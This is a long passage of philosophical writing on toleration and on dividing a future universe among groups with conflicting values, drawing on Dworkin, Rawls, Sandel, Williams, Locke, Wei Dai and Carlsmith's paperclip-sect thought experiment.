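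Hart also thought that Dworkin had misdescribed what is wrong when a majority forbids a minority's way of life. Dworkin had connected the wrong with inequality, since the minority loses because others think less of it or of how it lives. Hart thought the wrong was the loss of freedom. Suppose one majority closes a small sect's temple because it despises the sect, and another closes an identical temple because it wants the land for a car park. The second majority has only personal preferences, so Dworkin's argument doesn't protect the worshippers there, even though they have lost as much freedom as the worshippers at the first temple.

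A defender of Dworkin could reply to the first criticism that everyone has one vote but can have any number of preferences. If a utilitarian adds up satisfactions, a swimmer who also cares passionately about forty other swimmers may add more to the total than a playgoer who cares only about plays. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that people with many concerns might get too much weight. Giving everyone the same total weight to spread over whatever they care about would solve that.

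Dworkin put more emphasis on a different argument when he returned to the subject in "Do We Have a Right to Pornography?" (1981). His example is a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because he believes that they matter less. A utilitarian starts by assuming that everyone matters equally. If she gives weight to the Nazi's political preference, Jews will end up with less because of a belief that her own theory rejects. She can't be neutral between her theory and his, so she has to ignore his wish about what Jews should have, though she still has to count his wish for a comfortable house.

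This seems right about the Nazi, and it doesn't depend on counting anything twice. It also explains why a settlement could refuse to give an inquisitor any say over heretics in other domains. But it leaves much of Hart's first criticism unanswered, because many external preferences don't contradict the premise that everyone matters equally. An abolitionist, for example, wants slaves to count as much as anyone else, so the utilitarian can't call her a threat to equal treatment.

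### Objecting on someone else's behalf

If society ignores all external preferences to exclude malicious ones like the Nazi's, it also ignores concern for the victims of malice, like the abolitionist's. Her wish is external by definition because it is about other people's liberty.

The filter can help victims when their own preferences count, which weakens this objection. Suppose ten owners each gain 5 from slavery and ten slaves each lose 20. The total is 50 − 200 = −150, so a utilitarian would ban slavery even without counting abolitionists' preferences. Now add a thousand people elsewhere who believe that slaves deserve their condition and who each gain 1 from knowing that it continues. If their preferences count, the total becomes +850 and slavery stays. An abolitionist should want the filter here, even though it excludes her own preference, because it also excludes those thousand people's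 preferences and still counts the slaves'.

The filter does serious harm when the victims' own preferences don't count. Suppose 30 spectators at B's arena each gain 1, 50 objectors elsewhere each lose 2, and ten animals each lose 20. If society filters out the objectors and doesn't count animals, the total is +30 and the arena stays open. The total would be the same if each animal lost 2,000, because the animals' suffering could have affected the decision only through the objectors' preferences. Young children are in a similar position, as are people who have learned from childhood to want the treatment they get.

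Counting the objectors again would bring the total to 30 − 100 = −70 and close the arena. This is the right answer for a poor reason, because how many people have heard about a practice, and how upset they are, is a bad measure of how badly it treats its victims. With only ten objectors, the total would be +10 and the arena would stay open, although the animals would suffer just as much. If the animals turned out to be machines that feel nothing, the 50 objectors would still close an arena that hurt nobody.

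The objectors would agree. They claim that animals matter, not that society should close the arena to spare the objectors' feelings. They want the animals' 200 included in the sum, which would make the total −170 without counting the objectors at all. So Dworkin's filter is quite defensible once everyone who matters is counted. But B and C disagree about who matters. A settlement that filters out C's preference and lets B decide who counts in B's domain therefore takes B's side, even though the filtering looks like a neutral accounting step.

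Harsanyi's narrower exclusion avoids part of this problem, because C's concern for the animals is not malicious and would still count. But then victims with more sympathisers would get more weight. If a million people sympathised with the bears in one arena and nobody sympathised with the rats in the next, the bears' pain would weigh more than an equal amount of the rats' pain. Dworkin's complaint about the swimmers applies even more strongly here, because the rats have no votes to offset their lack of sympathisers.

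It can also be hard to say which preferences are antisocial. A sadist's clearly are, and so are those of an inquisitor who burns heretics because he enjoys it. But another inquisitor might burn them out of goodwill, sincerely believing that the fire will save them from eternal torment. Harsanyi had a further test that might exclude this inquisitor's preference. He thought that only a person's true preferences should count, meaning those the person would have with all the relevant facts and careful reasoning. If there is no eternal torment, the second inquisitor's preference rests on a mistake and would not count. But applying the test would mean declaring his religion false in a settlement that needs his group's agreement.

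## Can factions set aside a disagreement about grave wrongs?

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls looked for terms that people could accept without first deciding whose religion or philosophy is true. He was writing about the citizens of a single democracy, but groups dividing a universe would need such terms too.

### Terms that don't depend on who is right

Rawls thought that free people who reason carefully and in good faith will go on disagreeing about God, morality and the best way to live, because evidence on such questions is hard to weigh, people rank values differently, and their upbringing affects their judgement. He called this the *fact of reasonable pluralism*. He thought only oppression could make a whole society share one *comprehensive doctrine*, his term for a religious, philosophical or moral view that covers much or all of life. He counted the moral philosophy of his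 earlier book as one such doctrine, and no longer expected everyone in a just society to accept it.

Rainer Forst (2017), in *Political Liberalism: A Kantian View*, finds a similar argument in Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant who wrote against forced conversion in 1685. Bayle observed that persecutors on every side give the same justification, that they have the truth and so their violence is a good work. Since the sides disagree about what the truth is, this justification can't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with the persecutor.

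Rawls called people *reasonable* if they will propose fair terms and keep them as long as others do, and if they accept that sensible people can disagree about comprehensive doctrines. A reasonable Catholic can believe that Islam is false, but she won't use the state to suppress it, even if Catholics have enough votes.

Reasonable people need terms that do not depend on any one doctrine, which Rawls called a *political conception of justice*. Such a conception covers only society's main institutions, and it starts from the ideas that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation between them. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) allowed for a family of these conceptions. All of them give everyone certain basic rights and liberties, put these ahead of other social aims, and ensure that everyone has enough means to use them.

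Whoever proposes terms must also think that others, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably accept those terms without being deceived or pressured. Rawls called this the *criterion of reciprocity*. In one of his examples, the Protestant reformer John Calvin wanted to burn Michael Servetus at the stake. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but Calvin couldn't expect him to accept them.

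Officials and candidates for office should therefore defend their positions on the most basic political questions by *public reason*, that is, by giving reasons drawn from a political conception. A senator can quote the parable of the Good Samaritan to support aid to the poor, as long as in due course she also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the Gospel. Rawls considered this a moral duty, not a legal one, and he didn't apply it to what people say in churches, universities or newspapers.

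### Consensus and truce

People can accept the same political conception for different reasons. One citizen may support freedom of religion because she thinks God wants faith to be free, and another because she thinks people should choose their own lives. Rawls called this an *overlapping consensus*. His 1997 essay gives the example of Abdullahi An-Na'im, who argued that Muslims should interpret Islamic law according to Muhammad's earlier teachings in Mecca. On this interpretation, Islamic law itself supports constitutional democracy, equality between men and women, and complete freedom of religion.

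A truce can look the same from outside as an overlapping consensus. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other where neither could win, but each would have imposed its own faith if it could. Rawls called this a *modus vivendi*. The difference lies in what a group would do if it became stronger. In an overlapping consensus, as Forst explains, people keep supporting the terms even if their own view becomes dominant. Rawls thought that the Catholic Church had made this change at the Second Vatican Council, when it endorsed religious freedom for everyone. The endorsement ended an ambiguity that the theologian John Courtney Murray described as a double standard, with freedom for the Church where Catholics were a minority and privilege where they were a majority.

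A truce is more fragile when factions want certain things not to happen anywhere, including in other factions' shares. Suppose two factions each hold half the world, and either could start a war that would destroy a fifth of everything and give the rest to the winner. One of them thinks it has a 60% chance of winning.

- If it cares only about having as large a domain as possible, peace is worth 0.5 to it and war is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It keeps the peace.
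- If it also values its rival's way of life at −0.5, peace is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. War is worth 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32, because defeat would leave the rival in charge of everything that survived. It goes to war.

The second kind of group has more to lose from defeat, but victory would also end a practice it hates, and at these odds that gain outweighs the extra loss.

Another of Rawls's examples is uncomfortably similar to share-preserving pluralism. In it, everyone in a democracy accepts a constitution that protects their liberties, but no group will accept its own doctrine losing influence, and each will disobey laws that it thinks weaken its position. Rawls thought that these people also accept democracy for the wrong reasons, since equal citizens must accept legitimate laws even if their own doctrine might decline under them. A group that joins a divided universe only because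 the settlement guarantees its share of influence has a similar attitude. If its members began leaving for other groups, it might try to stop them or abandon the settlement.

### Is it unreasonable to care about the whole?

Rawls called a doctrine unreasonable if it can't support a constitutional democracy with equal basic liberties. His examples include the divine right of kings, dictatorship and many forms of religious fundamentalism. People who hold such doctrines may say that religious or philosophical truth overrides fair terms. Rawls replied that their doctrine is politically unreasonable, and that "within political liberalism nothing more need be said". But he didn't conclude that society should suppress such doctrines. He thought the same principles of justice determine how far to tolerate any doctrine, reasonable or not, based on the conduct they allow.

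A doctrine can be reasonable even if its followers care about what happens everywhere. Quakers oppose all war, but Rawls assumed that they accept democracy and obey its laws while openly declaring their dissent. A religious movement could likewise be reasonable while hoping that every galaxy will worship its god, provided it relied on persuasion. It would be unreasonable if its members wanted to use political power to establish their religion, even if they hadn't yet tried. The Catholics and Protestants who kept the peace only because they couldn't win were unreasonable in Rawls's sense.

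This restraint requires some believers to give up much more than others do. Rizvi, in *Testing the Limits of Liberalism*, points out that a Quaker who accepts a government that wages war must think that at least some political values outweigh religious ones. Rizvi doubts that a doctrine is still comprehensive once its followers let something else decide political questions. He also imagines a group that accepts all of Rawls's terms unless they endanger its members' salvation. Its members give up nothing by renouncing force if they think that forced worship is worthless, but they give up a great deal if they think that children brought up outside the faith will suffer for ever.

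Rawls answered that a believer can rank salvation above every political value and still think that God limits what people may do to bring it about. Many believers think this. With those who don't, the most one can do is argue from their own beliefs that they could accept the terms. Rawls called this *conjecture*. It may work, as An-Na'im hoped it would with Islamic law, but some people will understand the argument and still reject it.

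### Lincoln and Douglas on slavery

The philosopher Michael Sandel thought that Rawls was asking people to set aside too much. Sandel (1994), in a review also titled *Political Liberalism*, began with Rawls's concession that some comprehensive doctrines may be true. If one of them is true, it might show that a wrong is so grave that stopping it matters more than cooperation and mutual respect. Sandel argued that Rawls couldn't reply that politics and religion deal with different subjects, because then they would never conflict, and Rawls wouldn't need to claim, as he repeatedly did, that political values normally outweigh the others. Sandel concluded that whether it is reasonable to set aside a grave moral question depends partly on which answer to it is true.

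His main example comes from the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, rivals for a United States Senate seat. They disagreed about slavery in the western territories. Douglas wanted to let the people of each territory decide, a policy called *popular sovereignty*. He argued that people were bound to disagree about the morality of slavery, and that the national government would risk civil war if it took a side. For political purposes, he claimed not to care how the territories voted.

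Douglas was proposing a division into domains for the familiar reason that it would let people who disagreed about right and wrong live in peace. Sandel notes that the debate was more about whether the nation should set aside the moral question of slavery than about whether slavery was wrong.

Lincoln replied that leaving slavery alone made sense only if it wasn't wrong. He argued that people could be indifferent to a vote on something harmless, but nobody who thought slavery was wrong could consistently say that "he don't care whether a wrong is voted up or voted down". Douglas held that any community that wanted slaves had a right to have them. Lincoln agreed that this would follow if slavery wasn't wrong, but said that nobody could have a right to do wrong.

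Lincoln's last step does not always hold. People have a right to do many things that are wrong, such as insulting a grieving neighbour. Someone can also think that a practice is wrong but that outsiders would make matters worse by trying to stop it. Lincoln himself wanted to keep slavery from spreading to the territories rather than abolish it everywhere at once, but he insisted that the government should treat it as a wrong in the meantime. A settlement for the universe could similarly leave B's existing arenas alone but condemn them, and ban arenas in newly settled galaxies.

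So Lincoln's argument doesn't rule out every compromise with a grave wrong, and an abolitionist can accept a border to prevent a war. But how much the compromise sacrifices depends on who is right. Letting each territory decide would be a minor concession if slavery were harmless, but if slavery is a great evil, slaves suffer it so that everybody else can have peace.

### Does equal liberty settle the matter?

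Sandel expected modern liberals to side with Lincoln but doubted that Rawls could explain why. American abolitionists usually called slavery a sin, and a follower of Immanuel Kant would say that it fails to treat people as ends in themselves. Both arguments rest on comprehensive doctrines. Rawls could appeal to the idea of equal citizenship in American political culture, but in 1858 that culture was arguably compatible with slavery. The Constitution required the return of fugitive slaves, and the Supreme Court had ruled in *Dred Scott* that African-Americans were not citizens. Douglas argued that the Declaration of Independence asserted only that the colonists were equal to the British, a reading Sandel thought was not implausible.

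Rawls replied that rejecting slavery is a clear case of securing equal basic liberties, which any reasonable political conception must do. Lincoln's position was therefore reasonable and Douglas's was not, and one can reach this judgment without relying on religion or Kant's philosophy. No reason for holding people as slaves could meet the criterion of reciprocity. Rawls also denied that a country's existing institutions determine what counts as a political value. Forst supports this reading with a passage in the 1993 book about Alexander Stephens, who held that the North should respect the South's shared understandings about slavery. Rawls thought that answering Stephens would require political philosophy, which would be unnecessary if shared understandings were enough to settle the question.

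This is a good answer to the charge that Rawls has to side with Douglas. But it doesn't refute Sandel's more general claim, because it puts the moral judgement that slavery is wrong into the terms themselves. Including that judgement allows people to set aside their religious differences about why slavery is wrong.

Citizens keep these liberties in every domain, as Rawls's first principle already required. Rawls wrote that a domain "is not a kind of space, or place". For example, a church doesn't have to elect its bishops, but it can't stop its members from leaving.

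A slave-owner could accept all of this for citizens but deny that slaves are citizens. Suppose a territory has 60 settlers and 40 slaves, and the settlers vote 40 to 20 for slavery. If the slaves could vote and all opposed slavery, it would lose by 60 to 40. Letting the people decide gives opposite results depending on who counts as the people, and the vote can't settle who counts.

Rawls does have an answer for the slave-owner. He regards people as free and equal because they have two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for forming and revising a view of the good life. Slaves plainly had both. They could keep agreements, make plans and object to their treatment, as any slave-owner could see.

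But hens can't propose or reject terms. Rawls gives children basic rights as future citizens, but no hen will ever become a citizen, so the criterion of reciprocity doesn't fill the gap he left about animals. This doesn't mean B may do as it likes. Rawls's strict limits on political argument apply only to constitutional essentials and basic justice. If the treatment of animals falls outside these, C's members could campaign in a shared democracy for a ban on arenas, give their real reasons, and perhaps win the vote. A settlement that gives B sole control of its domain takes away that opportunity.

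### Abortion and the limits of a fair vote

Abortion is another case where people disagree about who counts. Many liberals want the state to take no side on when human life begins and to let each woman decide. Sandel answered that if the Catholic Church is right, and abortion is morally the same as murder, this policy allows about 1.5 million killings a year. A liberal would then have to defend the policy the way people defend wars in which civilians die. Sandel didn't oppose a right to abortion. He thought one could defend it by showing that an early fetus differs morally from a child, but that means taking a side.

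Rawls thought that citizens who follow public reason could reach different conclusions about abortion. Opponents of abortion can make their case without relying on Church authority, as Cardinal Joseph Bernardin did by appealing to public peace, the protection of human rights and commonly accepted moral standards. Rawls held that citizens should vote for the position they sincerely find most reasonable, and that the result is legitimate law even if it is mistaken. Catholics who lose the vote don't have to have abortions and can keep arguing against the law, but in his view they shouldn't resist it by force.

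This may be the best way for such people to live together, but Rawls wouldn't accept it for slavery. If a majority voted to enslave a minority, he would call the law illegitimate, even after a courteous debate. So a person who accepts a vote on abortion but not on slavery must think that abortion violates nobody's basic liberties, or at least that reasonable people can think so. Someone who believes that a fetus is the equal of an adult has no reason to treat the two cases differently. She can also point out that many people in 1858 doubted that slaves were equal to other people, so widespread doubt can't by itself make a vote legitimate.

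Sandel also complained that public reason kept the most relevant arguments out of politics. The 1993 version restricted how citizens voted and campaigned on basic questions, and Rawls suggested testing an argument by imagining it in a Supreme Court opinion. An opponent of abortion couldn't campaign on the belief that a fetus is a person, and supporters of abortion rights couldn't answer that Catholic doctrine is mistaken. Rawls compared this to the rules that keep illegally obtained evidence out of criminal trials. Sandel pointed out that people judge those rules partly by how many criminals go free, so the harm done by excluding a moral argument should depend partly on whether it is sound. He thought people could also respect each other's convictions by listening to and challenging them.

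The 1997 version partly meets this complaint, because people can now bring in their doctrines at any time if they give public reasons in due course. Rawls thought that the abolitionists passed this test easily, since their religious arguments supported basic constitutional values. But someone who has only a religious argument still has to find a public reason.

### Disagreement about justice itself

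Rawls asks people to set aside their views of the good life and agree on justice instead, so he needs them to disagree less about justice than about the good life. Sandel doubted that they do. Citizens of modern democracies argue about taxes, health care, immigration and capital punishment as persistently as they argue about religion. Some disputes about justice are over how to apply a shared principle, as when people who all support free speech disagree about whether it covers racial insults. But libertarians reject Rawls's principle that economic inequalities must benefit the worst off, because they think taxing the rich to help the poor violates the rights of the rich.

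According to Sandel, Rawls has to hold that the libertarians' disagreement isn't reasonable, though Rawls never says so explicitly. Sandel found Rawls's arguments against the libertarians convincing. But if good arguments can justify imposing a contested view of justice, he saw no reason why they couldn't also justify acting on a contested view of morality. On gay rights, for example, he argued that people could examine the claim that homosexuality is wrong in the same way that Rawls examines libertarianism, and might find the arguments against that claim at least as strong.

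Gerald Gaus takes this further in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*. He argues that if nobody can expect a reasonable citizen to endorse a doctrine that conflicts with her own, the same should be true of any single belief that conflicts with her other reasonable beliefs. For example, "People who work hard deserve more than those who do not" isn't a comprehensive doctrine, and most Americans accept it, but Rawls does not. Gaus concludes that the distinction Rawls needs is between beliefs that reasonable people dispute and beliefs that they don't. He thinks that reasonable people dispute most of politics, and that the part they agree on is small and very abstract.

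By 1997 Rawls had conceded some of this. He presented his own theory as only one of a family of political conceptions, and left citizens to settle conflicts between them by voting. Citizens then have to agree on little more than the basic liberties, the priority of those liberties, and adequate means for everyone. A strict libertarian would still not agree, because she denies that the state owes anyone adequate means.

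Groups dividing a universe would also disagree about how large each share should be. Suppose one group has a million members and another has nine million, and the smaller group was the first to reach 80% of the galaxies. The smaller group gets half of all the galaxies if groups have equal claims, a tenth if individuals do, and 80% if first arrivals keep what they find. Each rule has serious defenders, so whoever draws the borders has to choose one and defend it against people who reject it. It would then be odd for them to tell C that they can't consider its case against the arenas because people disagree about it.

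### What if one of the doctrines is true?

Wei Dai, who had pressed Christiano on the meaning of the strategy-stealing assumption, raised a larger version of Sandel's worry about truth. He was responding to a proposal to give AI systems goals built from people's preferences, including their preferences about which preferences to have. Dai asked what would happen if *moral realism* were correct, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. One possible example is total hedonic utilitarianism, which says that the best future is the one with the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. Dai thought the outcome would be terrible if this theory were true and the proposal devoted only a small fraction of the universe's resources to following it.

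Suppose people who hold the true theory own 2% of the universe, and the other 98% contains nothing that the theory counts as good or bad. The universe then achieves 2% of the value it could have had. The other groups could all have parochial values and be delighted with their domains, so a survey of everyone's satisfaction would not reveal the loss.

Dai wasn't confident that moral realism is correct, but he objected to plans that assume it is false. The proposal's author answered that moral realism seemed less coherent to him the more he worked on the problem, but that he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular theory. He added that on some versions of realism, different people could have different moral truths. A division might then lose very little, though it loses nearly everything if Dai's example is right. If someone defends the division by saying that nothing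 is at stake beyond what each group wants, they are therefore in much the same position as Douglas, whose neutrality made sense only if slavery wasn't wrong.

Even if one theory is true, its followers have no obvious right to everyone else's domain. Every other faction could make the same claim, as Bayle saw. If a hundred factions hold theories that exclude each other, at least 99 of them are mistaken. A war between them would favor the stronger factions, and strength has no clear connection with being right.

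Dai instead saw some small hope that people would find methods for philosophy as widely accepted as those of mathematics and science. If they didn't, he thought the world would probably need to coordinate to stop competition from fixing its values before anyone had worked out what they should be. A division could leave time to work that out if the groups stayed free to change how they used their shares. A theory that guided 2% of the universe at first could come to guide 51% if the owners of half the rest accepted it, and no one would lose control of their share.

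That depends on how well people reflect. Dai thought that many people have terrible preferences about how to revise their own values, and that different starting points would probably lead them to different conclusions, which can't all be right if moral realism is correct. A settlement that lets every group reflect in its own way and then act on its conclusions forever could make many of their mistakes permanent.

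## What does toleration ask of a group that objects to how others live?

*Toleration* means putting up with something one thinks is wrong. A future divided among groups that disapprove of each other would need a great deal of it. A group can spend centuries trying to persuade its neighbours that they are wrong, but until it succeeds, it has to decide whether to tolerate what they do.

### Objecting and holding back

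In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, Rainer Forst breaks the idea into three parts:

- *Objection*: the tolerant person thinks that a practice is wrong or bad.
- *Acceptance*: she has reasons to let it continue that outweigh her objection without removing it.
- *Rejection*: at some point the reasons against the practice become stronger than the reasons for putting up with it, and her toleration ends.

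For example, a woman may think the church next door teaches harmful nonsense but believe that people should choose their own religion. She may still call the police if the church starts beating children.

Forst adds that toleration must be voluntary. If the woman would close the church but can't, she is merely enduring it. But she can be tolerant without having the power to close it. A member of a weak minority is tolerant if she wouldn't suppress other people's practices even if she could.

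A group that cares only about what happens in its own domain has nothing to tolerate in other domains. A rose-grower who has no objection to her neighbour's beans isn't tolerating them, because she is indifferent to them or perhaps approves. Toleration between domains exists only because some groups also care about what happens outside their own. If none did, groups could live in peace without being tolerant.

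Toleration doesn't make a group like the result any better. If Group C leaves B's arenas alone because it respects B's right to run its own domain, C still finds the outcome worse than an empty universe. A settlement could therefore last for ever because people who hate what it has produced still tolerate it.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as an objection, as John Horton discusses in a chapter of David Heyd's *Toleration* (1996). Mary Warnock thought she was being tolerant when she said nothing about a daughter's boyfriend who wore sandals with his suits, but Peter Nicholson reserved the word for cases of moral disapproval. Horton saw a good reason for Nicholson's caution, because if any strong dislike counts, a racist who stops himself from discriminating shows the virtue of tolerance. Forst points out that the racist would even become more tolerant as his hatred grew, as long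 as he kept holding back. Forst answers that nobody should ask the racist to be tolerant, because he needs to give up his prejudice.

One can't tell from the idea of toleration alone which objections people should restrain, drop or act on. Forst says these judgements have to come from elsewhere, such as a theory of justice.

### Williams on an impossible virtue

Bernard Williams thought that toleration seems both necessary and impossible. As he put it, toleration "is required only for the intolerable". In "Toleration: An Impossible Virtue?", the opening chapter of Heyd's collection, he observed that groups need it when they disagree deeply and their only alternative to living together is war. But in those circumstances at least one group usually thinks the other is disastrously wrong, and perhaps that the other group's elders are keeping the young from the truth.

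Williams separated the practice of toleration from the virtue. The practice requires only that one group puts up with another, and it can have several causes. After Europe's wars of religion, some people came to doubt that anyone could know which church was right, and others decided that God didn't much mind how Christians worshipped. Both concluded that less was at stake than those fighting had believed. This brought peace, but people who don't much care what their neighbours believe don't need the virtue of toleration. A balance of power can also produce the practice, as in Rawls's modus vivendi, though Williams thought such arrangements notoriously unstable.

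Having the virtue of toleration is harder, because a person has to think a practice is thoroughly wrong and also see some good in letting it continue. Williams thought this is consistent if the good lies in other people's autonomy, their freedom to run their own lives, rather than in the practice itself. But the people who most need tolerating are often those who care least about autonomy. A liberal can appeal to autonomy to explain why she tolerates a strict sect, but that gives the sect no reason to tolerate her. Williams concluded that liberals can't claim their toleration is neutral between competing values.

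Someone with the virtue Williams described cares both about what distant strangers do and about their freedom to do it, while someone with purely parochial values cares about neither. So groups that a division leaves dissatisfied may also be the ones with a principled reason to respect its borders. If B's members chose to fight each other in the arenas, respect for their autonomy would be a good reason for C to leave them alone. That reason is much weaker if the fighters are animals that B has put there.

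A tolerated group's position also depends on the terms of toleration, and Forst describes four kinds. A majority may permit a minority to live by its own beliefs as long as the minority accepts a lower status, as France did with its Protestants in the Edict of Nantes of 1598. Groups of similar strength may leave each other alone to avoid a costly conflict. Citizens may respect each other as political equals and look for rules that all of them can accept. Or they may admire something in each other's way of life. Admiration is too much to ask of C, and permission from a dominant group would defeat the purpose of giving every group its own share. That leaves a truce or mutual respect. But respect requires rules that C can accept too, and a rule giving B sole authority over its own arenas may not qualify.

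Williams himself didn't place his main hopes in the virtue of toleration. He thought that international commerce encouraged scepticism about fanatics, that people could see how much misery intolerance caused, and that extreme groups, when faced with power, would recognise that they had to settle for coexistence. He also thought the modern world made it harder for a society to enforce one creed for long while shutting out foreign influence. Groups in separate galaxies, however, might again find it easy to enforce one creed and keep foreign influence out.

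### Locke on other people's souls

John Locke published his case for religious toleration in 1689. His opponents held that Christian rulers had a duty to suppress religious error. According to Goldie's *Locke on Religious Toleration*, their favourite text was a line from one of Jesus's parables, "compel them to come in", which St Augustine had read as permission to use force.

Locke thought governments exist to protect people's lives, liberty and possessions, and another man's damnation takes none of these from me. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration*, he left each man to care for his own eternal happiness and wrote that its loss cannot "turn to another man's prejudice" (harm). He also thought people were inconsistent. In a passage quoted in Mack's *Locke on Toleration*, he observed that nobody is angry with a neighbour who sows his land badly or drinks away his money in taverns, but the whole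 neighbourhood is in uproar if the same man stays away from church.

The uproar shows that Locke knew how much people cared about each other's worship, so he wasn't assuming that they cared only about their own. His claim was about rights. A woman may find her brother's damnation the worst thing she can imagine, but he hasn't wronged her by holding the wrong beliefs. Locke granted that idolatry is a sin, but replied that greed and idleness are sins too, and that nobody expects a magistrate to punish them, because they violate no one else's rights. So caring about everyone's soul doesn't undermine Locke's argument, as long as people have no rights over each other's souls.

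Locke's argument requires that a false belief harm only the person who holds it. But a father who teaches his children a false religion may, in his neighbours' opinion, damn them too. If God sent plagues to cities that sheltered heretics, one man's heresy would endanger everybody's life, and Locke's principle would allow the magistrate to act. Locke's exceptions show how widely this kind of reasoning can be applied. He refused to tolerate atheists because he thought promises couldn't bind them, and Catholics partly because he thought they served a foreign prince.

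Locke also considered what a congregation may do to those in its power. It may not sacrifice infants, because killing them is unlawful everywhere else. But a man called Meliboeus may kill his own calf at home, so he may also kill it in a religious meeting, since this injures nobody. Locke thought that the infant had rights but the calf was property. C would answer that killing the calf injures the calf. But C could also use the rule about infants against any domain that mistreats people. Locke's argument limits what rulers may do to their subjects, so it protects a heretic in B's domain from B as well as from C.

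### Can force save anyone?

Locke also had an argument aimed at people who felt responsible for everyone's salvation. He argued that salvation requires sincere belief, and that fines and prisons can change only what people say and do. If he was right, even those who persecute their neighbours out of love have no reason to do so.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, replied in 1690 that force could still help. He restated the point in *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691), writing that force may do some service "indirectly and at a distance". A man who faces a fine for missing church may start attending, hear arguments he would otherwise have ignored, and sincerely change his mind. Nicholas Jolley, writing for Oxford University Press, compares this with Pascal's view that people can't simply decide to believe but can go to Mass and mix with believers until faith comes. Locke answered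 that such force would not produce sincere belief. His third letter fills 405 pages in his collected works, and he was writing a fourth when he died in 1704.

Augustine had defended religious coercion long before Proast did. He had once argued that nobody could force a person's conscience, but he changed his mind during a conflict with a breakaway church. He cited Catholics whom force had brought back to what he considered the true faith. He now supported coercion partly out of love for those in error, which had earlier been one of his reasons for toleration.

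In *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron asked whether Locke's argument could persuade anyone today not to persecute, and judged it "inadequate and unconvincing". One reason to agree with him is the size of the stakes. Suppose that a fine costs a dissenter 1 and that salvation is worth 1,000,000 to him. If the fine has a one in a thousand chance of leading him to sincere belief, its expected benefit to him is 1,000, and someone who loves him will impose it. Locke's argument would stop such a person only if the chance were below one in a million. Even then, it would show only that persecution is useless, and its victims have a stronger complaint than that.

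*Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* defends Locke, arguing that Waldron misread him and that Locke expected persecution to fail because of how its victims react. Suppose fines convert one dissenter in a thousand but harden two others who would otherwise have converted. The expected benefit is then negative, so the enormous value of salvation becomes a reason against the fine. This is a better argument than the claim that force can never affect belief. But it depends on how people respond, and a more skilful persecutor might avoid provoking them.

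Locke made a stronger point when he wrote that "every church is orthodox to itself". Like Bayle, he saw that if rulers may enforce the true religion, each will enforce his own, and where their religions conflict, at most one can be right. Someone who wants as many souls saved as possible therefore has a reason to oppose enforcement everywhere, however certain she is of her own faith. This argument appeals directly to a value about the whole, so it doesn't depend on salvation being each person's own concern. It would be much less persuasive to a ruler who governed everyone and had no rivals.

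### The people who love paperclips

Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) examines what a group may do when it disapproves of its neighbours but none of its own rights are at stake. "Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer. Carlsmith imagines a human sect whose members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but want most of all to spend their own money making paperclips. They keep boxes of paperclips in their gardens and garages, and the richer members own whole warehouses of them.

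A liberal would normally say that neighbours who make paperclips are minding their own business, as are neighbours who listen to noise music, collect stamps, watch bad television while drunk, or are Mormons (whose polygamy John Stuart Mill disliked but did not want outsiders to suppress). Wanting to stop the paperclip-making is a meddling preference. Carlsmith observes that many moral theories produce such preferences because they include an *axiology*, a ranking of whole worlds by how good they are, and an axiology "is no respecter of boundaries". If the drunk man would get more pleasure from Mozart, a utilitarian has to say that the world would be better if he listened to Mozart instead. One could rank worlds only by how well people respect each other's boundaries, but Carlsmith thinks that hardly anyone does.

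The sect now prospers, because its members are cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than anyone else, and all their trades are honest and voluntary. Everyone gets richer, but the sect grows fastest and is soon more powerful than all other groups combined. It still obeys the law and respects other people's homes, which are enormous by today's standards. Its paperclip business involves no suffering or slavery. But most of the future's resources, including most of the galaxies, go to paperclips.

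How bad this is for everyone else depends on what they wanted. Suppose they own 100 units of wealth today, which is nearly all there is, and later own 5,000 while the sect owns 95,000. They are fifty times richer, but their share of the world's wealth has fallen from almost everything to 5%. Someone who wanted a comfortable house and time with her family has done extremely well, but someone who wanted as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs, has lost 95% of the future to something she considers worthless. Share-preserving pluralism would have prevented this by keeping each group's proportion fixed, whereas Carlsmith's liberal norms protect what people own, regardless of their share of the total.

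Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly everything into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but that it differs in kind from killing people and taking what they have. He compares the difference to that between racing another country to settle empty land and defending one's own country against an invader. Distant galaxies don't yet belong to anyone, so a group that dislikes paperclips may compete for those galaxies. But it can't treat the paperclip sect as an aggressor, and if it attacks, it becomes the aggressor itself. Carlsmith also warns that if people accept more and more differences in values as grounds for force, they will end up with violence, uniform values, or uniform values imposed by violence.

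A rival of the sect might admit that its members have attacked nobody and still ask why empty galaxies should go to whoever is best at acquiring them. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have settled such questions. He asks, for instance, whether one could tax rich paperclip-lovers to help a multitude of poor staple-lovers. He also accepts that a world can keep every basic liberal norm and still be horrifying because it has lost love, joy and even consciousness. To prevent that, people who care about these things need enough power to preserve them.

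The sect is easy to tolerate partly because nothing suffers in its warehouses. Carlsmith doesn't extend the same tolerance to everything that happens on private property. Nobody may torture a child, even in his own living room, and Carlsmith thinks the same would apply to a digital mind that could suffer on a home computer. Outsiders who step in are often protecting another boundary, since the parents' ownership of the house doesn't cancel the child's claim to her own body. Carlsmith thinks a visitor to peaceful aliens who made paperclips and never suffered should mostly leave them alone, however much the visitor preferred fun to paperclips.

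Carlsmith admits that drawing this line takes a moral stand and probably requires specific human values. A sadist who says that his victims don't matter is disputing the rule itself, so pointing to the boundary of his yard doesn't answer him. It also isn't obvious who has boundaries of their own. Carlsmith is open to tolerating sophisticated agents even if they aren't conscious, and his tentative test includes whether they would have been good cooperation partners in other circumstances. Hens would do badly on that test, though his concern about suffering could still protect them. Some groups, including those whose doctrines Rawls called unreasonable, may refuse to respect any boundaries, and Carlsmith accepts that liberals would need force to defend themselves against them.

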